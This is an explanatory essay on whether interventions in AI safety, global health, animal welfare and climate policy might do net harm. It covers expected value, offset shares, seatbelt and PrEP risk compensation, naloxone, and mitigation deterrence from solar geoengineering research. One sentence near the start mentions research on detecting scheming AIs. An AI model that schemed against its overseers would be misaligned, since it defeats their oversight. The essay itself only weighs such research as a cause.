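# Sign uncertainty in global health, animal welfare and climate interventions, compared with AI safety

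## The objection to AI safety work, and the reply that every cause has the same problem

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an intervention's total effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). It arises wherever people try to do good on a large scale. Mosquito nets against malaria, campaigns to free hens from cages and carbon taxes all have intended effects that most people would welcome. But they also change how people behave, affect people and animals their designers did not have in mind, and may have consequences that last for generations. In total, they might do much less good than their designers promised, or more harm than good.

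Critics have asked the same question about AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. Its technical staff are mostly researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, who test models for dangerous behaviour, study their inner workings and look for ways to make them do what people intend. The rest of the field consists of policy researchers, officials and campaigners, who design rules for AI developers and press governments to adopt them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents do technical work and 500 do non-technical work, up from about 400 in total in 2022. Some readers thought the estimate too low because it leaves out people who work on AI safety at organisations that do not use the label.

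### The objection

AI safety work might speed up or worsen what it aims to prevent. A technique that makes AI systems more dependable also makes them more attractive to build and sell, so it may bring forward the systems that safety workers fear. Reassuring research may lead people to relax too early. If these effects are large enough, the work does more harm than good, and nobody has good measurements of their size. Critics conclude that the sign of AI safety work is unknown, which they see as a reason to put one's money and career elsewhere.

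Some people in the field concede much of this. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later moved to AI, said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that even research on detecting scheming AIs could do tremendous harm, for instance by drawing people away from an approach that would have worked. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the better technical projects have about 60 to 40 odds of helping rather than hurting, judged a few decades from now. Karnofsky mostly agreed that those odds were reasonable for a goal that limited, but he put the chance of doing good over the whole long-run future at "50+ε%", a tiny amount above half.

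Wiblin also said that most projects will probably make no difference, so the 60 to 40 odds apply only to cases where a project matters. Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, paraphrase Karnofsky as seeing a 49% chance of making things worse, which omits the possibility of having no effect.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, go further. On certain assumptions, they argue, one should expect safety measures to do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. Chalk for her hands will get her higher before she does, so a friend who knows she will fall should refuse her the chalk. The AI version has four premises:

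- A serious AI failure will happen at some point.
- The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect things to go.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure, and so raise the power one should expect AI to have by then.
- Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, an apparently sound argument for a conclusion that is hard to believe, and they find it harder to answer than they would like. Its weak point is the step from a worse first failure to greater total harm. In one of their own examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the attack on the village can be stopped. Stopping it raises the toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but 2,000 fewer people die overall. They agree that one should save the village.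 They doubt that AI is much like this case, because an early disaster might prompt precautions that avert a later one. Whether it would is a question of fact about how societies respond to accidents, which cannot be answered from the four premises.

### The reply

Defenders of AI safety often answer that every serious cause is in the same position. Set out in steps, the reply is:

1. Leading interventions in global health, animal welfare and climate policy also have uncertain signs.
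2. The uncertainty about AI safety work is not much greater.
3. Errors in the other fields are not much easier to find and correct.

So sign uncertainty is no special reason against AI safety work.

This reply is an argument from parity, so it would not show that AI safety work does good. Someone who accepted every step could respond by giving up on malaria nets as well. The reply has force against people who already think nets are worth buying but hold AI safety to a stricter standard.

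Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether AI is really more prone to accidental harm than global health or animal welfare, where people can also champion the wrong idea or make enemies. Karnofsky replied that in global health nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while in AI some coalition is trying to do the opposite of whatever a person is trying to do. Karnofsky called this difference "directional ambiguity". But Karnofsky thought that how broadly effects are counted mattered more, because a bed net's odds of doing good are also very close to 50/50 if its effects on all future generations are included.

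The comparison therefore depends heavily on counting the same range of effects for both causes. It would be unfair to judge nets by the children they protect over the next few years and AI safety by its effects over the next billion. If we count effects broadly for both, the claim that AI safety's uncertainty is not much greater looks plausible, because both are near even odds. If we count them narrowly for both, the claim looks weaker. Karnofsky recommended global poverty and farm animal welfare to people who want a small but robustly positive impact, and gave AI safety odds no better than 60 to 40. The broad count also matters more for AI safety because many of its workers chose the field for the sake of the long-run future, whereas a donor who buys nets may only want fewer children to die this year, and can succeed at that whatever happens in a thousand years.

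If the climber argument is sound, it also counts against the reply that every cause has the same problem. Cappelen and colleagues deny that it is an argument against safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous over time, and locking a front door does not produce more powerful burglars. On their view, AI safety is unusual because its success allows the hazard to grow.

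Brinkman and colleagues describe "hidden failure", in which an AI safety project has users, citations and funding but still makes things worse without its staff noticing. Establishing whether health, animal and climate programmes are better at catching their mistakes requires examining their record.

### Chance of harm and expected value

The objection can seem stronger than it is if one slides from "this might do harm" to "one should expect this to do harm". Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Take a programme with a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm:

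0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 7 − 3 = +4

The programme's actual effect could be good or bad, but its expected value is positive (7 − 3 = 4). If the bad outcome were three times as bad and the probabilities stayed the same, the expected value would be negative (7 − 9 = −2). The chance of harm is 30% in both cases, so we can't decide whether to go ahead from that figure alone.

However, near-even odds of good and bad outcomes shrink the expected value. When the two outcomes are equally large and the chance of the good one is *p*, the expected value is (2*p* − 1) times their size. With outcomes of 10 units, odds of 60 to 40 give 2 units and odds of 51 to 49 give 0.2. A cause with 51 to 49 odds therefore needs stakes ten times as large to match one with 60 to 40 odds. Many AI safety workers believe the stakes of their work are much more than ten times as large as those of other causes. Karnofsky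 thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on, but he doubts that it beats the others by several orders of magnitude, and he gives sign uncertainty as a main reason.

Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling every kind of AI safety work at once would have only a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed, reasoning that noise falls as the sample grows. As an idealised case, suppose each of 1,100 workers independently has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. The total is then positive about 74% of the time, and with 10,000 such workers about 98% of the time. This result depends on independence. If the whole field relies on one assumption, say about whether faster progress is dangerous, adding people compounds any mistake in it, and the chance that the total is positive stays close to the chance that the assumption is right.

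The ability to catch errors also affects expected value, which is why the reply needs its premise about correction. The programme with a 70% chance of +10 and a 30% chance of −10 has an expected value of 4. If its managers can recognise the bad case early and stop after one unit of harm, the expected value rises to 6.7. Two causes with the same initial odds can therefore differ considerably in value if only one has managers who can do this.

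### Offset share and backfire

Where researchers have measured how far people's responses undo an intervention, one number makes the results comparable. The offset share is the part of the predicted benefit that the responses cancel:

offset share = 1 − (actual benefit ÷ predicted benefit)

Suppose the designers of a climate policy predict that it will cut emissions by 100 tonnes. If it cuts them by 60, the offset share is 1 − 60/100, or 40%. Emissions still fall, but by less than predicted. If emissions instead rise by 20 tonnes, the actual benefit is −20 and the offset share is 1 − (−20/100), or 120%. An offset share above 100% is a backfire, meaning that the policy worsened the outcome it was meant to improve. A negative offset share means that the intervention did better than predicted.

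Energy economists use the same formula to calculate how much of an expected energy saving is lost because efficiency makes energy services cheaper. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) describes a British model in which a 5% efficiency improvement cuts energy use by 3.5% in the short run, when the offset share is 30%, and by 2.5% in the long run, when the share is 50%. *Investigating the Effects of Eco-Friendly Service Options on Rebound Behavior in Ride-Hailing* (2026) calls an offset share below 100% "diminishing", one of exactly 100% "neutralizing" and one above 100% "negating".

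An offset share below 100% does not guarantee a positive sign, because the intervention also has costs. Suppose cutting the full 100 tonnes would be worth $5,000 and the policy costs $2,000. At an offset share of 40%, the remaining benefit is $3,000, so the policy is worth having. At 60%, it breaks even. At 80%, emissions still fall by 20 tonnes, but that reduction is worth only $1,000, so the total effect is negative.

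### Where sign uncertainty comes from

Doubts about an intervention's sign have three sources, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One source of sign uncertainty is responses that undo the intended benefit. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, reports an argument by Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes that automatically enrolling American workers in pension plans can reduce total saving. More workers join, but many stay at the low default contribution of 3% of pay when they would have chosen a higher rate. With invented figures, if 50 of 100 equally paid workers would have saved 8% unprompted, and 90 save 3% under the scheme, saving falls from 4% of payroll to 2.7%. The harm is to the same outcome that the designers wanted to improve, so payroll records or a trial could settle whether the scheme raises or lowers saving.

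Side effects on others are another source of sign uncertainty when people disagree about how much those others count. Suppose a health programme does 10 units of good to people and, because the people it saves eat meat, causes 40 units of suffering to chickens. If a unit of chicken suffering has weight *w* relative to a unit of human good, the total is 10 − 40*w*. This is positive if *w* is below a quarter and negative if it is above, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the sign. Part of the sign uncertainty in AI safety is of this kind, since some people think that keeping humans in control of more capable minds is the whole point and others are not sure that it is desirable.

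Interventions also have long-run effects that nobody can estimate. A commenter on *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, an essay about acting without knowledge of distant consequences, pointed out that these effects could reverse the sign of GiveWell's figures for its recommended charities if GiveWell could include them properly. Calculating expected value requires a probability for each outcome, and here there may be no probability that anyone could justify. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, and more trials would not obviously resolve it.

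In 1991, the economist Albert Hirschman drew up a similar list of objections that opponents raise against almost any reform. In Sunstein's summary, these are perversity (the reform aggravates the problem), futility (it does not reduce the problem) and jeopardy (it endangers something else of value). In the terms used here, perversity is an offset share above 100%, futility is one close to 100%, and jeopardy is a harmful side effect. Hirschman thought such objections were sometimes true, but that people made them far more often than the facts warranted because pointing out a paradox makes a person look clever. Sunstein found much the same with "nudges", policies that steer people without forcing them. A few aggravate the problem and some do nothing, but critics often allege both without evidence. It is easy to invent a plausible story about how an intervention might backfire, whether it is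 a pension default, a mosquito net or a safety test for an AI model, but the story is little evidence of the sign until someone has estimated the size of the effect.

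## Risk compensation: seatbelts, HIV prevention and vaccines

Risk compensation means behaving less carefully because one is better protected. A driver who wears a seatbelt may go faster, and someone who takes a drug against HIV may stop using condoms. Some researchers use the term for a stronger idea, also known as risk homeostasis, that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to return to it, so no safety measure can work. A study that finds people offset only part of the added protection supports the weaker idea but counts against the stronger one, which is partly why researchers with similar data disagree about whether risk compensation exists.

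### Trading safety for speed

The economist Sam Peltzman, who made the idea famous in 1975, described drivers as choosing between safety and "driving intensity", by which he meant speed, thrills and so on. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, turns this into a small model:

accident risk = driving intensity ÷ safety of the car

If a car becomes twice as safe, an engineer who expects people to drive as before will predict half the risk. But going faster now adds half as much risk as it did, so the driver has a reason to speed up. On the other hand, the safer car leaves the driver better off, and the driver may use some of that gain to be safer still. The result depends on which effect is larger. In the textbook's example, they cancel out. The driver's satisfaction is (1 − risk) × intensity, and the best choice is a risk of 50% (a deliberately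 unrealistic figure) whether the car's safety is 1 or 2. The driver turns all the extra safety into speed, so the offset share is 100%, although the driver is happier.

With other preferences, the offset can be smaller or larger. If a measure halves the risk of each exposure, total risk rises only if people more than double their exposure. If it removes 90% of the risk, exposure would have to grow more than tenfold. Most people will not change their habits that much, because extra speed or pleasure is worth less the more of it they have. The offset is therefore likely to be partial, but economic theory does not rule out a backfire. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, worked out the conditions under which people's response more than cancels the direct effect.

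This reasoning applies only to the person protected. If drivers with belts have 10% more collisions, they may still be safer overall, but pedestrians face 10% more danger without a belt to offset it. *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003) presents a model in which rules that make accidents less harmful to the driver increase the harm to third parties, while rules that make accidents rarer reduce it.

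Selection can hide risk compensation or be mistaken for it, because people who adopt protection may already differ from those who don't. Careful people often adopt protection first, which makes it seem to work better than it does. Other people adopt protection because they are in unusual danger. The protected group then has more accidents or infections than everyone else, even if nobody has become less careful.

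### Seatbelts

Peltzman studied the safety devices that the US government had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. His figures over time suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents.

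Later work found a smaller response. One critic pointed out that Peltzman's death rates mixed cars with motorcycles. After accounting for this and dropping some doubtful proxy measures, the critic found that regulation had reduced deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work", but he stands by the theory and thinks the remaining dispute is about the size of the response.

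The most influential test is Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), which used annual data on US states from 1983 to 1997, including roadside counts of front-seat belt use. Deaths were higher in states where more people wore belts, which Cohen and Einav attribute to people buckling up where the roads are dangerous. They therefore compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that came from new laws. The timing of those laws depended mostly on political calendars, so it worked somewhat like an experiment. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for laws that let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else.

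More belt use meant fewer deaths among people in cars. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year. They found no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt can affect only by changing how the driver behaves. That estimate is imprecise, but even at the unfavourable end of its 95% range, in their linear model, extra deaths outside cars would cancel only about 40% of the lives saved inside them. In a different version of the analysis, however, the stricter laws were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. Cohen and Einav could not explain this, but doubted that riskier driving was the cause, because belt use itself showed no such effect.

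Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these findings and extended the data to 2019. The stricter laws reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9%. Most of their tests again showed no harm to people outside cars. But in several tests that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose after states moved from the weaker kind of law to the stricter one, so some harm to third parties remains possible.

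The US road safety agency had expected much more from the rise to 90%: 5,536 lives a year. Using Cohen and Einav's upper estimate of 3,000,

offset share = 1 − (3,000 ÷ 5,536) = 46%

With their lower estimate of 1,500, it is 73%. Cohen and Einav trace the gap to the agency's use of belt-wearing rates among drivers in fatal crashes, which differ from the rates that observers record at the roadside, so reckless driving does not explain it. An offset share can be high simply because the prediction was too optimistic.

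Crash tests and studies of police crash reports suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states find a reduction of about 10%. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) attribute this gap to the first two methods ignoring who wears belts and how belts change driving. But part of the gap arises because a new law changes the behaviour of only some drivers. Average belt use before the laws was 31%. If belts cut a wearer's risk of death by 45% and a strict law raises use to 53%, deaths should fall by about 11.5%. The measured fall of 5 to 9% then implies an offset share of roughly 20 to 60%. Risk compensation may explain some of this shortfall, but the most reckless drivers are also the least likely to obey a belt law, which would produce the same shortfall even if nobody drove differently.

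Drivers may offset more of the benefit of other safety devices. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers are an extreme case because their job is to use any added safety to go faster.

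### HIV prevention

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a course of antiviral drugs, usually a daily pill, that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. In the early placebo-controlled trials, participants did not know whether they were taking the real drug or whether it worked, so they had little reason to take more risks. Such trials can measure a drug's biological effect but largely miss the behavioural response. An open-label trial, in which participants know what they are taking, can capture both.

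*The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* (Gafos, Horne and colleagues, 2018) describes the open-label PROUD trial, which recruited at 13 sexual health clinics in England. Nearly all the participants were men who have sex with men, and all had recently had sex without a condom. The researchers offered PrEP to a random half at once and asked the rest to wait a year. The waiting group had 9 HIV infections per 100 people per year, and the offer of PrEP reduced that rate by 86%. A larger share of the PrEP group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, but most other behaviour was similar. Rates of other sexually transmitted infections did not differ significantly once the researchers allowed for differences in testing. In interviews with 41 participants, about half of those who had used PrEP said they had dropped some other precautions, and half described no change.

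The 86% figure already includes the effect of any extra risk-taking during the trial. So for HIV, the sign is clear.

Evidence on condom use is more mixed. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes two reviews that reached different conclusions. The first covered 18 studies, mostly randomised trials in which participants knew they might be taking a placebo, and found no link between PrEP and riskier sex. The second covered 16 open-label studies of men who have sex with men, most of which found an increase. Responses also vary by place. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* reports that condom use fell at a Madrid clinic while the number of partners stayed stable. *Increased condom use among key populations using oral PrEP in Kenya* (Manguro, Musau and colleagues, 2022) found that condom use rose.

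Other infections can rise while HIV falls because condoms protect against many infections and PrEP protects only against HIV. Take 1,000 men who would have 90 new HIV infections and 400 other infections in a year. Suppose they start taking a drug that blocks 90% of HIV transmission, and their exposure to all these infections rises by half:

- HIV infections fall from 90 to 13.5 (90 × 0.1 × 1.5).
- Other infections rise from 400 to 600.

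The men's behaviour has offset only 6% of the predicted benefit against HIV, but it has also caused 200 other infections. Most of those will be easier to treat than HIV, so the net effect still looks good. However, Gafos and colleagues note a concern that more infections will mean more drug resistance. Regular testing could limit the rise in infections. *HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis for female sex workers* cites models of men who have sex with men in which finding and treating infections early limits the rise.

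It is harder to say how much of the rise in other infections PrEP causes. *Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,326 PrEP users in and around Copenhagen. Their rate of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis rose from 35 per 100 people per year before PrEP to 81 on it. Much of this increase came from more frequent testing, and adjusting for testing and age reduced it to 35%. In the weekly figures, infections began to rise 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP, so the drug cannot have caused that early rise. More likely, people sought PrEP when they were taking more risks.

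The timing does not show why infections stayed high afterwards. A recent infection was also one way to qualify for PrEP in Denmark, which inflates the rate just before people started. When von Schreeb and colleagues left out the six months before people started PrEP, the adjusted increase was 91%, though they warn that this may understate the earlier rate. There was no comparison group of people who wanted PrEP and could not get it, so the effect of the drug cannot be separated from the reasons people asked for it.

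Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, collected the latest systematic reviews of several protective measures and found no sign of risk compensation for PrEP, male circumcision, helmets or HPV vaccination. They note that observational studies report risk compensation more often than experiments do, and they count this against the observational studies. For PrEP, that conclusion is premature because the use of a placebo can suppress risk compensation in experiments. For circumcision, which also lowers the risk of HIV, the review they quote found "little evidence" of riskier behaviour but covered only a few studies. Circumcision protects only partially, so a smaller drop in condom use could cancel its benefit than if it protected fully.

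### Vaccines and masks

Some people feared that vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of most cervical cancer, would encourage young people to have riskier sex. The review that Mantzari and colleagues cite covered 20 studies and found no link between vaccination and riskier sex. Vaccinated people were less likely to have unprotected sex, judging by their own reports and their rates of sexually transmitted infection. Selection might explain that difference, if more cautious people or families are keener on vaccination. But only a strong selection effect could hide a large increase in risk-taking across so many studies.

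Mantzari and colleagues mainly examined whether face masks would make people careless about COVID-19. They found six randomised trials of masks against respiratory infections that had also measured hand hygiene, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. Masks did not reduce hand washing in any of the trials, and in two the mask groups reported washing more. But none of the trials was designed to detect risk compensation or measured whether people kept their distance. Mantzari and colleagues nonetheless called the theory a "dead horse" that needed burying. Their evidence weighs against risk compensation large enough to make masks harmful, but it is too limited to rule out a modest effect.

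They were writing in July 2020, before COVID-19 vaccines were available. The response to those vaccines is harder to measure than the response to masks in a trial. Older and more cautious people tended to get vaccinated first, and governments lifted restrictions as vaccination spread, so people went out more for reasons unrelated to feeling protected.

In theory, a vaccine that protects only partially could do harm this way, because people who feel safe can still catch and spread the disease. In Talamàs and Vohra's (2020) model, from *Free and perfectly safe but only partially effective vaccines can harm everyone*, vaccinated people mix more, which can raise everyone's chance of infection and leave everyone worse off. The model shows that such harm is possible, but it doesn't show that any real vaccine has caused it.

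### Has risk compensation ever caused a backfire?

None of the well-measured cases here has an offset share clearly above 100%. Strict seatbelt laws saved lives overall, and PrEP sharply reduced HIV. Peltzman's original estimate and the Formula One study come close to 100%, but the first has not held up and the second concerns a few professional racers. Some older studies linked seatbelt use to more deaths, which would be a backfire if the belts caused them. Cohen and Einav found the same pattern in their own data, but it disappeared once they accounted for people buckling up in dangerous conditions. Risk compensation therefore gives little support to the claim that leading health interventions have uncertain signs, at least for the outcome each one was meant to improve.

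Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, is the strongest candidate for a backfire. The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared US states that widened access to it at different times. They found no overall fall in opioid deaths, and a rise in the Midwest, which would put the offset share there above 100%. They suggested that some people took more dangerous doses because an overdose had become less likely to kill them. Critics replied that the date of a law is a poor guide to when naloxone reached drug users, and that illicit fentanyl, a much deadlier opioid, was spreading through the same states in the same years. Other economists found that these laws reduced deaths. Even if Doleac and Mukherjee are right about the totals, riskier drug use may not be the whole explanation, because someone saved by naloxone can die of a later overdose without having become less careful.

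## Does research on solar geoengineering weaken emissions cuts?

Solar geoengineering, also known as solar radiation modification, would cool the Earth by reflecting slightly more sunlight into space. Critics fear that even researching it will lead governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions more slowly. This worry resembles risk compensation, but it concerns a protection that does not exist yet. It also resembles the claim that reassuring AI safety research may lead people to relax too early, though for geoengineering, social scientists have at least tried to measure the effect.

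### A remedy that leaves the cause in place

The leading proposal is to spray fine reflective particles into the stratosphere. Sulfur pollution already cools the planet in a similar way. Lazard (2026) reports in *Planetary Power* that a large programme could start to lower the average global temperature within months. But it would also change rainfall, and climate models differ on whether some regions would get more or less rain.

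The particles would not remove carbon dioxide, so the gas would keep acidifying the oceans. The UK's Royal Society, in *Solar radiation modification*, therefore describes the technique as masking warming without addressing its root causes. If governments abruptly stopped spraying while greenhouse gas levels were still high, temperatures could rise by 1 to 2°C within a couple of decades, according to the University of Exeter. Every year of delay in cutting emissions would add to the warming the particles had to mask.

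Mitigation deterrence is the weakening of emissions cuts ("mitigation") caused by the prospect of another remedy for warming. Many people call it moral hazard, a term from insurance. Someone with theft insurance, for example, has less reason to lock the door. The climate economist Gernot Wagner considers the term a misnomer, since merely discussing solar geoengineering doesn't insure anyone. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a brief that draws on an article by Wagner and Christine Merk, describes the worry as one remedy "crowding out" another. In the book *Geoengineering*, Wagner prefers "mitigation deterrence" or, more bluntly, "mitigation obstruction".

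The two phrases suggest different culprits, and people who raise the worry often run together three claims:

- Individuals who hear about solar geoengineering lose the motivation to do something about climate change themselves.
- Voters withdraw their support for policies that cut emissions.
- Governments and fossil fuel interests use the prospect as an excuse for delay.

Most of the experiments concern individuals and voters.

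### Experiments on individuals and voters

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave some members of a representative sample of 2,284 Americans information about solar geoengineering. Others read about climate change in general or about an unrelated topic. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the study to climate charities and click links to climate petitions. They also answered questions about a carbon tax and their own plans to cut emissions. The information about solar geoengineering had no significant effect. Such a result can mean that a study was too small, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data are precise enough to rule out an effect above a chosen size. These tests suggested that there was no meaningfully large effect.

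Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, ran three experiments on Facebook in 2018 and 2019 with about 340,000 users. They paid for adverts from a large American environmental group and counted how many people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. In the first experiment, adverts that mentioned solar geoengineering generally drew about as many likes as matching adverts about clean technology. But in adverts that attacked "Big Oil", adding solar geoengineering reduced likes among liberals and increased them among conservatives.

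The newsletter results were less reassuring, as sign-ups fell among both liberals and moderates. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after seeing an advert about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89% to 1.25% after one about solar geoengineering. Merk and Wagner interpret this as crowding out, but the lowest figure came from an advert that told people not to be distracted by solar geoengineering and asked for help with cutting emissions. Some readers may have felt less worried about the climate, while others may have found an unfamiliar technology confusing or unpleasant and scrolled on. When Merk and Wagner used the same adverts to ask for likes, solar geoengineering did not significantly reduce the response in any political group.

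The most direct test of the effect on voters is a survey experiment by Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*. They randomly assigned 2,509 US residents to read a short text about solar geoengineering, one about the need to cut emissions, both or neither. Everyone then rated eight climate policies, such as a carbon tax and stricter fuel efficiency standards. The solar geoengineering text did not significantly change average support, but it made people less confident that technology could solve the problem without large emissions cuts, and more inclined to think that failure to cut emissions would force the world to use risky technology. Some researchers call this a "clarion call", because people who learn that scientists are considering something so drastic may conclude that climate change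 is worse than they thought.

These studies tested people one at a time, but governments also respond to what they expect of each other. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, tried to capture this with a game for 120 students in groups of three. In each round, every player had 100 units of experimental money and could invest some of it in mitigation, which reduced losses for the whole group. In half of the sessions, players could also deploy geoengineering from the sixth round onwards, after seeing how much the group had mitigated. Geoengineering was free, but it could not prevent all the losses, and too much of it was harmful. Players differed in how much they wanted, and the highest level that anyone chose applied to everyone.

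Players who could use geoengineering invested an average of 41 units in mitigation, compared with 33 for players who couldn't. They also used about 25% more geoengineering than was best for the group. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players invested more in mitigation to protect themselves from a partner who might overdo the geoengineering. Outside the game, a government that doesn't fear other countries' spraying, or expects to control the spraying itself, would not have this reason to cut emissions.

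A few studies did find deterrence. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* (2024), an overview from a media site about solar geoengineering, describes an experiment by Raimi and colleagues in which people read a very negative, neutral or very positive description of the technology. Support for emissions cuts fell only among people who read that it was a "great solution" that left little else to do. In a study by Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, learning about removing carbon dioxide from the air, a different remedy, reduced support for emissions cuts by making climate change seem less threatening. Merk and Wagner mention an earlier survey in which laypeople, but not experts, showed signs of moral hazard.

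The effect of a very positive description matters because most of the reassuring results come from balanced texts written by academics. A company selling the technology, or a politician looking for a reason to delay, would probably choose the version that reduced support. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that people relax as soon as they hear of solar geoengineering, but they are weaker evidence of how people would respond to years of advertising or political campaigning.

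### Politicians and organised interests

Antoan and colleagues concluded that concerns about moral hazard should not discourage research, as long as the public hears realistic messages. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, called this "a huge leap" in an online discussion of the study in October 2025. He was not surprised that a short text had only small effects on people's opinions, and he thought elites would probably decide what happens with solar geoengineering. Polls in the United States consistently find that most people want faster emissions cuts, but this has not led to policies that would deliver them. If public support has so little influence, an experiment showing that it holds steady cannot rule out that research weakens emissions cuts in other ways, such as through lobbying and investment.

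Douglas MacMartin, one of two climate scientists who replied, agreed that opinion surveys are a poor guide to government policy. But he doubted that people would treat solar geoengineering as permission to keep polluting, any more than they run red lights because they have airbags. Drivers do seem to have taken more risks with early airbags, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

Mike MacCracken argued that solar and wind power are now the cheapest sources of electricity, so the world is unlikely to return to coal and oil whatever people think about geoengineering. Corry answered that existing investments, high short-term returns on oil and gas, and the industry's political connections still hold back the transition. Cheap renewables do limit how much harm deterrence could do, because a power company that builds solar farms to save money has little reason to stop when it hears about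 geoengineering. But where cutting emissions is still expensive and depends on government pressure, a plausible excuse such as geoengineering could cause considerable delay.

In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, Bodansky and Parker (2021) argue that research can prevent a proposed remedy from weakening emissions cuts by exposing its flaws. Their main example is ocean iron fertilisation, which means adding iron to the sea so that algae grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to deep water when they die. When scientists proposed it in 1988, it seemed to offer a complete answer to global warming. Critics said that even safe field trials would create a moral hazard. More than a dozen experiments then cast doubt on how well it worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers turned to other methods. Bodansky and Parker suggest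 that without those trials, governments might have kept believing in it and tried it on a large scale in a crisis.

This example shows that research can make a remedy less tempting when the results are disappointing. Bodansky and Parker acknowledge that research on stratospheric particles might instead show that they are feasible and safe.

Bodansky and Parker's other example is the United Kingdom. In 2009 the Royal Society published a major report on geoengineering, and the government then funded three research projects on solar geoengineering. By 2021, UK emissions had fallen by more than 30% and the country had a legally binding net-zero target. As Bodansky and Parker say, nobody knows what the government would have done if it had never heard of the idea. They were also reassured that the projects ended in 2014 without renewal, which suggested that research does not inevitably lead to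 more research. This argument is now weaker, because the Royal Society says new public funding has put the UK at the forefront of the field.

*Solar Climate Intervention*, a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes Bodansky and Parker for treating the choice as one between research and no research. It recommends agreeing on binding international rules first, to limit the risk of deterring emissions cuts. Climate Analytics warns in *Solar radiation modification* that even discussing how to govern the technology could make it seem like a normal policy option.

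### What governments and investors have done

Solar geoengineering has quickly attracted more money and attention. A few years ago, hundreds of researchers signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The start-up Stardust hopes to sell its technology to governments, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). It has a commercial interest in continued warming, since governments that cut emissions quickly would need its product less.

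SRM360 wrote in 2024 that opponents of emissions cuts had rarely used solar geoengineering explicitly as an argument for delay. George David Banks, a conservative who advised the first Trump administration on energy and now runs a business advocacy group, came close to doing so in July 2026. He said that if he were in the White House he would support the technology as "a good insurance policy for continued fossil fuel use". Hiar (2026) described the remark as a new and counterintuitive way to win over Republicans in *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*.

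Most Republican action on solar geoengineering has been hostile. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have banned it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026), legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in the latest session to restrict solar geoengineering or related practices such as cloud seeding, and all but one failed. The Federation blames misinformation, including the belief that aircraft are secretly spraying the population with chemicals. In October 2026 an Alaskan borough chose to require permits instead of banning the practice.

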